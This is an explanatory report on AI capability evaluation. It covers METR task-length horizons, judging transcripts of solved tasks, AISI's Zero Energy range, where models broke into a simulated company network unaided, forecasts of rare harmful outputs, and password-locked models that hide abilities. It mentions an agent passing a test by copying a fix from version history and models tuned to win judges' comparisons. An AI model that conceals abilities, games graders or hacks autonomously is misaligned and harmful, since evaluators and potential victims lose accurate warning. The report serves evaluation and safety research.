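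The tasks have to be diverse because 300 versions of the same task might all miss the situation that would make the model fail in real use. They also need to be almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR has 228 tasks to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, fewer than Kwa requires for a single band.

### The longer suite of November 2026

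METR spent part of 2026 building harder tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for recent public models. The new suite adds tasks estimated to be far longer than those in the old one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also adds more open-ended work. Models fell short of people on tasks that call for judgment.

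Time horizons had continued to grow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

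Adding longer tasks to the suite fixes the most obvious problem, because a model can fail them, and those failures put an upper limit on its estimated horizon. It does less to reduce the noise in estimates of task length. If estimates for week-long tasks are as rough as the ones Barry checked, about four in five tasks listed at 40 hours would take between 10 and 160 hours. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between time and difficulty found in shorter tasks may not hold for longer ones. Difficulty could level off again beyond 30 hours, and a model's measured horizon would then rise quickly through that range without the model becoming much more capable.

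### Why the trend is firmer than its points

A reanalysis published on 29 November 2026 measured how far errors in the human times affect METR's conclusions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for the small number of people who attempted each task, for the guessed lengths and for failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves moved much more:

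- Treating the human times as uncertain widened the models' intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task takes them more than six hours, but METR leaves such attempts out, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.
- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

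The last of these errors does not affect the trend. If METR's professionals were slow enough to make every task length 2.3 times too long, every model's horizon would also be 2.3 times too long. A doubling is a ratio of two horizons, so the factor cancels.

Errors that affect only one model don't cancel, but they matter less because the trend covers a wide range. GPT-2, released in February 2019, had a horizon of about 2 seconds. Opus 4.6, released seven years later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is 14.4 doublings in 84 months, or one every 5.8 months. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 were only 6 hours, there would be 13.4 doublings, or one every 6.3 months. If it were 24 hours, the doubling time would be 5.5 months. An error of a factor of two in the last point changes the doubling time by less than 8%, and the models in between reduce the effect further.

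All the models also attempt mostly the same tasks. If the suite has too many easy ones, every model's result goes up, so Kwa notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious, since they affect recent models more than old ones. If METR's staff overestimate how long the long tasks take but time short ones correctly, progress will look faster than it is. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may instead have assigned its better professionals to the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more data.

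The trend is also less certain over short periods and depends on which tasks are in the suite. METR's switch from 170 tasks to 228 left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days, partly because the oldest models kept their previous estimates. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend over this shorter period. This change is larger than any in the November reanalysis, which altered the human times but kept the same tasks.

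Small differences in the doubling time add up in a projection. Kwa and colleagues extended their original trend to predict that a model would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in late 2026, models would reach 167 hours by the middle of 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or by early 2028 with one of seven months.

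## Transcripts of solved tasks: evidence left after scores stop separating models

METR built longer tasks to address its shortage of hard ones, but this is slow and expensive. Evaluators can also look for more evidence in the tasks that models already solve. A transcript is the full record of a model's work on a task, including its reasoning, messages and use of software tools. In October 2026, researchers showed that transcripts of solved tasks can predict how models will do on harder ones, but their best method greatly underestimated the first models of a new kind.

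Transcripts would already be useful for many benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the benchmarks they studied were saturated, meaning that scores no longer separated the leading models. Older benchmarks were saturated more often, and keeping the test questions secret made no difference.

### Why a transcript can hold more evidence than a score

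Two coding agents can pass the same bug-fixing test even if one finds and repairs the fault while the other copies the repair from the project's version history. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this to argue that evaluators should read transcripts as well as report scores. It also cites a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench.

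A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the point precisely. A grader computes the score from the transcript and a fixed marking rule, so

I(ability; score) ≤ I(ability; transcript)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits one variable provides about another. The two sides are equal only if the transcript adds nothing about ability once we know the score.

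On a saturated benchmark, strong and weak systems both solve nearly every task, so a pass is almost no evidence about which one we are testing. But suppose transcripts show that strong systems check their answers in 80% of the tasks they solve and weak ones in 40%. If the system we are testing is strong, seeing whether it checked its answer adds an average of 0.48 bits of evidence in its favour per solved task, so about nine independent tasks give twenty-to-one evidence that it is strong.

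This calculation requires knowing the 80% and the 40%, and we can learn those only from systems whose ability we have already measured.

The inequality also does not account for how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with encryption. To a reader with unlimited computing power, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, but a real reader learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. Two methods applied to the same transcripts can therefore recover very different amounts of evidence.

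### A precedent from tests of people

Exam researchers had already tried this with people. In *Accurate Assessment via Process Data*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 2,304 adults who had attempted all 14 tasks in an international survey. The tasks used simulated email, web pages and spreadsheets, and the computer logged every action. Two tasks with their logs predicted performance on seven other tasks about as well as five tasks scored only by their results.

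Using the logs lowered the estimated ability of people who got the right result inefficiently, for example by typing out a long list of recipients instead of pressing "Reply to all". It raised the estimate for people who wrote the correct email but forgot to send it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, using the logs can't increase the average squared error. One assumption is that people's working habits are related to their results on other tasks only through the ability the test measures. For example, someone who double-clicks buttons should do no better or worse on those tasks than an equally able person who clicks once. If a habit affects results in some other way, the estimates can be biased.

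### Simulating a saturated benchmark

Hamada, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, tested the idea on language models. On a benchmark that is saturated today, nobody knows which of the top models is really better, so there is no way to check a prediction. They solved this by going back to past releases:

1. They sorted models by release date into periods, mostly of six months. For each period, the seven or eight models from the period before served as reference models, whose abilities the methods were allowed to know. The new models were the targets.
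2. They counted a task as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it at the first attempt.
3. They measured every model's true ability on the remaining, harder tasks, using item response theory.
4. They gave each method transcripts from up to 100 saturated tasks and asked it to predict the targets' abilities.

The methods used only transcripts of tasks that the model had solved. If failed tasks had been included, a good prediction could have relied on the failures, which an ordinary score already records, so it wouldn't have shown that the transcripts contained more information than the score.

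The tasks covered science, maths, coding and cybersecurity. The science and maths tasks were questions with short answers. In the coding and cybersecurity tasks, the models worked as agents, running commands and reading the output over many steps.

### Four ways to read a transcript

With nothing but perfect scores to go on, the best available guess is that a new model is as able as the average reference model. This was the baseline. Hamada and colleagues compared it with four methods:

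- Counted features: a program measures things like length, hedging words and the number of tool calls, and a formula fitted to the reference models turns these into an ability.
- Embeddings: an AI model converts each transcript into a long list of numbers that reflects its content, and a similar formula does the rest.
- Absolute scoring: a language model reads one transcript at a time and rates the capability of whatever wrote it from 1 to 10.
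- Pairwise judging: a language model reads two correct transcripts for the same task and picks the one from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders.

Pairwise judging works much like a chess rating, with the judge's preference in place of a win. The judge first compares the reference models with each other. Since their abilities are known, this shows how quickly the log-odds of being preferred rise with a lead in ability. If that rate is k, and a target's log-odds against some reference model are ℓ, then

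target's ability ≈ reference model's ability + ℓ/k

If k is 0.5 and the judge prefers the target 73% of the time, ℓ is about 1 and the target's estimated lead is 2 units. The method averages these estimates over reference models and benchmarks, with some pull towards the reference average.

The two judging methods gave different results on one physics question. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, whose measured science abilities were 0.01 and 1.71, both gave the right energy levels for a quantum system. The weaker model recalled the key fact, calling it "classic", while the stronger one derived it. When the judge compared the transcripts side by side, it preferred GLM-5.2's in both orders, but when it scored them separately, it gave each 6 out of 10.

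GLM-5.2's derivation also mistakenly gave the sum of the squares of +1 and −1 as 1, and the judge never noticed. The judge picked the right model because that model had written a derivation, regardless of whether the derivation was correct.

### How well the methods predicted ability

The main comparison used 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. The table gives the average squared error, with 95% intervals for the overall figures.

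| Method | All domains | Science | Maths | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 (0.88 to 1.87) | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 |
| Counted features | 0.86 (0.52 to 1.21) | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 (0.61 to 1.41) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.01 (0.67 to 1.35) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

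Pairwise judging cut the squared error by a factor of about 5.3. The typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability.

The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. In coding, the targets from early 2026 were on average about one unit more able than their reference models. A method could remove much of the baseline's error just by rating the new models higher, even if it couldn't tell them apart. In science, the eight targets from that period had abilities between about 1.2 and 1.8, so a typical error of half a unit is nearly as large as the whole range.

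The factor of 5.3 also depends on how the domains are combined. When Hamada and colleagues fitted a statistical model that let each method work better in some domains than in others, pairwise judging reduced error by a factor of about 2.4, to 0.42 times the baseline's (interval 0.20 to 0.93). The improvement was clear in coding and cybersecurity, but the intervals for science and maths included the possibility of no improvement.

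They also defined saturation fairly loosely, since weaker models could still fail a "saturated" task. When they kept only tasks that every reference and target model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. It was only 19% in coding but 118% in science, which is worse than the baseline. This stricter definition is closer to what an evaluator with a truly saturated benchmark would face, so the case for reading transcripts is much stronger for long agent tasks than for short questions.

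### Which parts of the transcript mattered

Hamada and colleagues removed the first, middle or last third of every transcript and ran the pairwise judging again. Most of these cuts made little difference, which suggests that evidence about ability is spread throughout the transcript. But in cybersecurity, removing the last third clearly made predictions worse.

In another test, the judge received only one third of each transcript at a time. In coding, any third was enough to beat the baseline by a wide margin. In cybersecurity only the last third was enough, and in science only the middle third.

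The kind of content mattered more than its position. Removing one type of content at a time showed that the useful evidence was concentrated in the models' reasoning and tool calls.

Transcripts from agent tasks were also useful outside their own domain. Coding transcripts predicted ability in cybersecurity with an error of 0.33, and cybersecurity transcripts predicted coding ability with an error of 0.35. Both kinds predicted ability in maths and science about as well as transcripts from those subjects did, but the reverse didn't work. Maths transcripts predicted coding ability with an error of 2.52, worse than the baseline's 2.14. An agent has to decide what to try next and recover from its mistakes, so its transcript may show more of what it can do.

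### When pairwise judging failed

Hamada and colleagues had enough older results in science and maths to repeat the experiment for five periods in each subject. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases.

| Targets released | Science, baseline | Science, pairwise | Maths, baseline | Maths, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
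| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Two of the failures are ties, probably because the judge's preferences didn't rise with ability among the reference models. When that happens, the method falls back on the baseline. An evaluator would at least notice the problem before making any predictions.

The failure in maths in early 2025 is more worrying. Five of the eight targets were among the first reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The judge and the other reference models came from late 2024, and none was a reasoning model. The squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary targets and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The estimates based on the judge's verdicts were between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low for all five. With errors that large, the success curve would predict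 a success rate of only 5% to 11% on tasks that such a model would solve half the time.

This happened because the method uses older models to learn how a model's written work relates to its ability, and that relationship changed when reasoning models arrived. The rate k comes entirely from comparisons between reference models, and the judge's standard for good work doesn't account for a kind of model that is new to it. The extra text was only part of the problem, since hiding the reasoning from the judge still left an error of 3.37. With five models, even that reduction could be chance.

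Counted features did far worse in the same period, with a squared error of 578 in maths. One of the features is the length of the visible reasoning. The formula was fitted to models that wrote little or none, so it could not be relied on for models that wrote thousands of words.

The method seems to depend on the targets being similar to the reference models, and the new models' greater ability doesn't explain the failure by itself. In the main comparison, the error of pairwise judging didn't grow as the targets' ability rose further above that of the strongest reference model. In a separate science experiment, errors were larger for targets two periods away from the reference models than for targets one period away (0.59 against 0.14), whether the targets were newer or older. When Hamada and colleagues used reference models from 2023 to predict science ability in early 2026, the error was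 10.39, compared with 0.25 for reference models from late 2025.

Reading more transcripts doesn't reliably improve the judge's predictions. In maths in early 2026, they got worse as it read more, probably because it kept making the same mistake. The method still had problems in that period even though the reference models included reasoning models by then. Coding and cybersecurity, where the method seems to work best, have results only from late 2025 onwards, so nobody knows how well it would have worked on the first reasoning models in those fields.

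### Ability or habit

A judge may be responding to a habit that happens to go along with ability. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) had language models compare answers on five benchmarks without being shown the correct ones. The resulting rankings of models closely matched rankings by accuracy, with 10% of model pairs in the wrong order. When the rankings used only comparisons in which both answers were right or both were wrong, that figure rose to only 16%.

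Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to what they call echo, in which a model fails to stop after its answer and repeats itself. Weaker models did this more. When the researchers added repetition to one of two answers that were both right or both wrong, the chance that the judge preferred that answer fell from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, adding repetition made little difference.

On a saturated benchmark, both answers are nearly always right, so habits like this influence the judge's ratings most where evaluators would want to use transcripts. A developer could train a model to stop after its answer, and the judge would then rate it higher even though it could solve no more tasks than before. Remeli and Hardt did not test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons.

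### Few models, and mostly open ones

The sample of 16 targets is small, and the targets are not independent. Twelve of them belong to four families (GLM, Kimi, Qwen and gpt-oss), and models from one developer often share training methods and writing habits, so the effective sample size is probably well below 16. Several targets also had an older relative among the reference models, which may have made them easier to place than a model from a new developer.

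Hamada and colleagues mainly used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their reasoning is visible. Companies usually hide the reasoning of the leading commercial models, and reasoning was one of the most useful parts of the transcript. To see how much losing it matters, the researchers hid the reasoning of all models and tested six commercial ones on coding: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, though by varying amounts.

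That is encouraging for coding, where the judge could still read the tool calls. The science and maths transcripts contain no tool calls, so if a company hides the reasoning, the judge has little more than the final answer to compare.

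## A hacking test with no successes, and then only successes

Evaluators can use transcripts to distinguish between models that solve every task. If a system fails every attempt, they can't tell whether it is unable to do the task or succeeds only rarely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, saw both outcomes on its hardest simulated company network. One OpenAI model never broke in, and two later ones broke in every time they finished a run.

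### The Zero Energy test

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into on its own. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no planted route. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI told the models only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems.

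The run counts below come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the medians come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

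Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching it. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so it had fewer ways in but also less to search.

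Even twelve successes out of twelve leave some doubt about the success rate. If the true rate were 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be 0.78^12, or about 5%. GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore plausibly fail about one run in five on the same network.

### What a run of failures allows

The same reasoning works for failures. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

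(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the system's success rate p were above the upper bound, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all n attempts. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of missing a rate of 1 in 1,000 |
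|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

A system that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts will almost always fail every attempt in a test of ten. With 10,000 attempts, the expected number of successes is ten, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000.

We can also measure this evidence in bits by comparing each possible success rate with a rate of zero. Ten failures give 10 bits of evidence against a success rate of 50%, but only 0.014 bits against a rate of 1 in 1,000. If GPT-5.6 Sol made as many attempts as GPT-6.2 Astra, its failures would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%.

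The bound also sets a likely minimum for the average cost of a success. If each attempt costs c dollars, a success costs c/p on average. If p is below 3/n, that is more than nc/3, a third of what the evaluator has spent. After $30,000 of failed attempts, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that a success costs more than about $10,000 on average. An attacker who expects to gain millions might consider that cheap.

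Tests of long tasks seldom include enough attempts to find rare successes. If a system succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, that many attempts on a single network would come to about $500,000.

### Failures with a common cause

The bound is much too low if the attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose a system would succeed in half its runs, but there is a 5% chance that a fault in the set-up, such as a missing tool, makes every run fail. Ten failures then have a probability of 5.1% instead of 0.1%. They give 4.3 bits of evidence, rather than 10, against the system being this capable, and further failures add almost nothing. To learn more, the evaluator has to check the set-up or change it.

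*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the set-up can matter. A small language model looked for nine weaknesses planted in a piece of software. It found all nine as part of a system with hand-built components, but without those components it found none by the study's stricter check and two by a looser one. If we treated the nine failures under the stricter check as independent attempts, the upper bound on the success rate would be 28%, but the full system's rate was 100%.

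Riegler and colleagues conclude that much of the ability came from the surrounding components rather than the model. That is a fair way to divide the credit, but anyone assessing what an attacker could do with the model has to consider the components too, because the attacker can build them.

Zero Energy is also only one network. The twelve runs show how GPT-6.2 Astra does on that network, but they count as only one observation of how it does on hardened networks in general. When METR ran a task repeatedly, the result was usually the same, so a model that always succeeds on one network might always fail on another.

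### Larger budgets and more attempts

A model may fail a run only because it ran out of time or tokens. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but a lower token limit would have changed that result. Half of the runs used at least 73.1 million tokens, so at least six would have counted as failures with a limit of 50 million, which AISI has used for shorter hacking tasks. AISI has also used a limit of 2.5 million to estimate cyber time horizons, a hacking version of METR's measure. If cost rises in line with tokens, even the $50 run used about 22 million. With a 2.5 million limit, the model would probably have failed every run, unless it could have used far fewer tokens.

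McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI studied this effect across seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), giving models between ten and 1,000 times the usual number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run and summarised their earlier work when it became too long to keep in full.

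Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, advanced maths, expert knowledge and command-line work, but helped less on some other benchmarks. With large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones, solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably. Testing with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets, which shows whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

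Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark. In one version of the experiment, the model learned whether each answer was right and stopped after a correct one. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of software bugs. Whether an evaluator should give such feedback depends on how the model would be used. Someone breaking into a network usually finds out whether an attempt has worked, but a doctor asking for a diagnosis can't tell the model which of its 999 answers is correct.

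Separate attempts are another way to spend a budget. If each has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 5%, 60 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. But an average of 5% across many tasks can hide large differences between them. If the model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 60 attempts at each task will solve only about half of the tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its changes. In those tasks, a long run can build on the model's earlier work, while each new attempt starts from the beginning.

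Evaluators can also record partial progress, which shows differences between runs that all fail. AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, divides an attack into 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them all. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 100 million tokens per run, completed between 11 and 22 steps and averaged 15.6. A pass-or-fail score would have counted all of these runs as failures. AISI also found that models were still making progress at the largest budgets it tested, so the average depends on the budget.

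### Different conditions and newer models

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier report by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI later saw GPT-6 Astra succeed on a hardened network in every completed run. The two results don't contradict each other, since the targets differed and testers can mean different things by "hardened". But anyone who took the first result as a limit on the model would have wrongly expected it to fail AISI's test.

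Because Zero Energy had no active defenders and gave the models extra access, the two Astra models' successes are weaker evidence that they could hack well-defended companies. The same conditions make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, because a model that fails with these advantages would probably also fail without them. Its failures are weaker evidence about how it would do against poorly defended networks, and The Decoder reported that it had nearly completed The Last Ones.

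A new model needs a new test, because gradual improvement at the individual steps of an attack can look like a sudden jump in how often the whole attack succeeds. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of its short network-attack challenges and GPT-6 Astra on 100%. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps in a row and allows no second chances. A model with a 94% chance at each step would complete the attack only 4.5% of the time, and would more likely than not fail twelve runs in a row. A model with a 99.9% chance at each step would complete it 95% of the time.

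That may be only part of the explanation. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. If this was a new ability, better reliability on familiar steps would not have been enough to solve Zero Energy.

Even an update to a model can let it get further in a test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. The Wilson intervals are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, so the difference could be luck. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

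### Forecasting events that a test never saw

A deployed model may receive millions of times more prompts than any evaluator can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to predict rare behaviour from a small test in which the behaviour never appears.

The method uses the fact that some prompts come closer than others to producing the behaviour. One might produce it once in a million tries and another once in a hundred, although both would probably look harmless if the evaluator tried each of them once. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can calculate the probability directly from the model, without waiting for the model to write it. The forecast then takes four steps:

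1. Draw a few hundred prompts at random and find each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums and minimums, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top end of many distributions. The line means that the logarithm of p moves towards zero by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically has a probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts 10^−2 for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the most dangerous in 100,000. A test with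 1,000 prompts would probably never show the behaviour, but the method predicts that wider use will include a prompt that produces it one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The new method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of its forecasts must have been very far off.

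Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the bell curve did so in 72%. When Jones and colleagues predicted the share of prompts that would cross a chosen danger threshold, the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude with the new method and more than 3 with the bell curve.

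They also tried a more realistic measure, sampling answers repeatedly and checking each for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any prompt's probability would exceed 50%. In another experiment, which used multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power, the average error was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points when no prompt in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most.

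These forecasts covered at most about a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts. Real use can involve a far larger increase, and nobody has checked whether the line holds at that scale. The fit also depends on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can change it. Most importantly, the method assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the tested ones, which won't be true if an attacker learns from each failure.

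The method would also be hard to apply to Zero Energy. A successful attack can take many forms, so an evaluator couldn't find the success rate by calculating the probability of a single piece of text. They would have to estimate it from repeated runs on each of many networks, and measuring a rate of 1 in 1,000 on just one network would take thousands of runs. For long agent tasks, partial progress is probably a more practical early warning.

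### Showing an ability and ruling it out

A single success shows that a system can do something under the test's conditions, because a success would be impossible if the true success rate were zero. No number of failures can show that the system is unable to do it, since failures are possible at every rate below 100% and can only make high rates less likely.

The success counts only if it didn't come from a person's help, a leaked answer or a grading mistake. If a test wrongly records a success in 1% of attempts, one recorded success is only about 50 times more likely for a system that succeeds half the time than for one that never does. That is 5.7 bits of evidence, which a second independent success would double. Zero Energy provides good evidence by this standard because it was new, the models worked without human help, and they succeeded 23 times between them.

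Those successes show what the models can do from their starting position, which, because of the configuration error, resembled that of an attacker already partly inside the network. AISI plans to test the next version of the range separately from outside and inside the network, according to Thesis9. It also describes the current results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since more computing power, better tools or a human partner might take the models further.

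Companies face this asymmetry when they decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

In August 2026, before releasing the first Astra model, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level. By November, it had concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the threshold, and AISI said its results supported that rating. AISI's results bear on the second condition, because successes on one suitable network are strong evidence that a model meets it. The first condition refers to many real systems, so showing that a model meets it would take successes on many different targets.

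## Models with locked abilities: how much elicitation uncovers

AISI regards its hacking results as a lower bound on what the models can do. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between what a system did in a test and what it would do with better elicitation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to close this gap. Developers can prompt a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or they can fine-tune the model by training it further on the task.

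It is hard to measure how far a test score falls below the highest score a model can reach, because nobody knows that highest score. If a model scores 40% with one prompt and 55% with a better one, the first score was at least 15 points too low. It may have been far lower than the model's best, since an untried prompt might raise the score to 80%.

Researchers have measured how much elicitation uncovers by building models whose maximum ability they know. They train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, then test how much of that ability each elicitation method recovers without the password.

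### A lock with a known ceiling

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. A prompt that asks the model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability.

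They made and tested each locked model in four steps:

1. Collect good answers from a capable model and poor ones from a much weaker model.
2. Train the capable model to give good answers when the password is present and to imitate the weak model otherwise.
3. Measure its score with the password, which is the ceiling, and without it, which is the starting point.
4. Try to raise the score without using the password.

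If a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The main experiments used DeepSeek and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model). Most of these models imitated one with 1 billion parameters. The tasks were solving programming and competition maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

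### How many examples open the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned the locked models on high-quality answers, many of them from GPT-4. On the three tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple choice, took a few hundred examples. Choosing one of four options conveys at most two bits, so each example gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution does.

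Training on one locked area of maths also restored performance in the others, and often did so even when each area had its own password. However, training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to restore performance in the locked ones.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but stayed well below their full ability, and extra examples didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude, and that this result weakens the conclusions from such tests. The problem is hard to avoid once a model is better at a task than anyone who could write examples for it.

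Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples. The model attempts problems, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In one version, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did much worse in maths, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that right answers were rare. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

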